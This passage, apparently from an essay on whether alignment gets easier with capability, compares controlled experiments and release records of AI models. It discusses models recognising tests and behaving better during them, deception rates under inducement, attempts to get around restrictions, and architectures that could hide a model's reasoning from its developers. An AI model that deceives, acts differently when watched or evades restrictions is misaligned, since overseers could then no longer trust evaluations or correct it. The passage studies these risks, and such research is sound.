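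The most serious problem is that models may recognise a test and behave better during it. Canale lists this as one reason measurements could be wrong, and notes that models' awareness of their situation has increased with scale. If more capable models recognise more tests, they would appear to misbehave less even if their conduct outside tests stayed the same. Chen and colleagues tried to limit this problem in their experiments on larger models by rejecting methods that made a model more aware of being tested.

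### Where the experiments and the releases disagree

Controlled studies and release records both show that developers can reduce many known faults but rarely eliminate them. They differ on whether more capable models are better aligned. Results mostly improve from one release to the next, but in experiments the effect of capability varies with the task, the fault and the developer.

The developers' own work probably explains much of this difference. Each release brings new safety training as well as more capability, so successive releases can improve even if capability alone has no effect. Experiments that compare models of different sizes are meant to separate the two. The newer Claude 4.5 Haiku scored higher than the larger Sonnet, which also fits this explanation. If it is right, the release record supports the view that alignment work is effective, but not the stronger view that alignment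 gets easier as AI becomes more capable.

Other disagreements arise because the tests measure different things. Anthropic's audit rated Opus 5 as better aligned than Sonnet 5, but *DecepEval* found similar rates of deception in the two models, with and without an inducement. The audit covers many kinds of behaviour, so Opus 5 could be better overall without being more honest under pressure. Deception rates near 100% in long test interactions are also consistent with Anthropic's figure of fewer than one in 10,000 for attempts to get around restrictions. Researchers designed those interactions to bring out deception, while Anthropic counted a different behaviour during normal work. A low rate in normal use is weak evidence about how a transformative system would behave, because such a system would face situations that today's users rarely create.

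### How much the results carry over

Even if transformative AI arrives early, it may not closely resemble the models in these studies. OpenAI reportedly built Astra with looped transformers, a modification of the standard design. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further, until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all. Such a model would still be a language model trained on human text, but developers would lose one of the main tools they now use to check its behaviour.

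How much good results should change anyone's mind depends on how likely they would be if alignment were very hard. Suppose good results have a 90% chance if AI built with current methods is moderately difficult to align, and still have a 60% chance if it is very difficult, because weak models can behave well even when much stronger ones would not. Good results then raise q only from 60% to 69%, and the difference between early and late arrival in the opening example grows from 18 points to 23. If good results had only a 30% chance in the very difficult case, q would rise to 82% and the difference to 30 points.

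People who agree about every test result can therefore draw different conclusions. Someone who thinks the serious faults will appear only in systems that can defeat human supervision would expect today's models to look fairly good whether alignment is hard or easy, and should barely change their estimate. The most informative experiments are ones that would probably turn out badly if alignment were very hard. For example, researchers could correct a fault in models of several sizes, put them through extensive reinforcement learning on unrelated long tasks, and see whether the fault returns more often in the larger ones.
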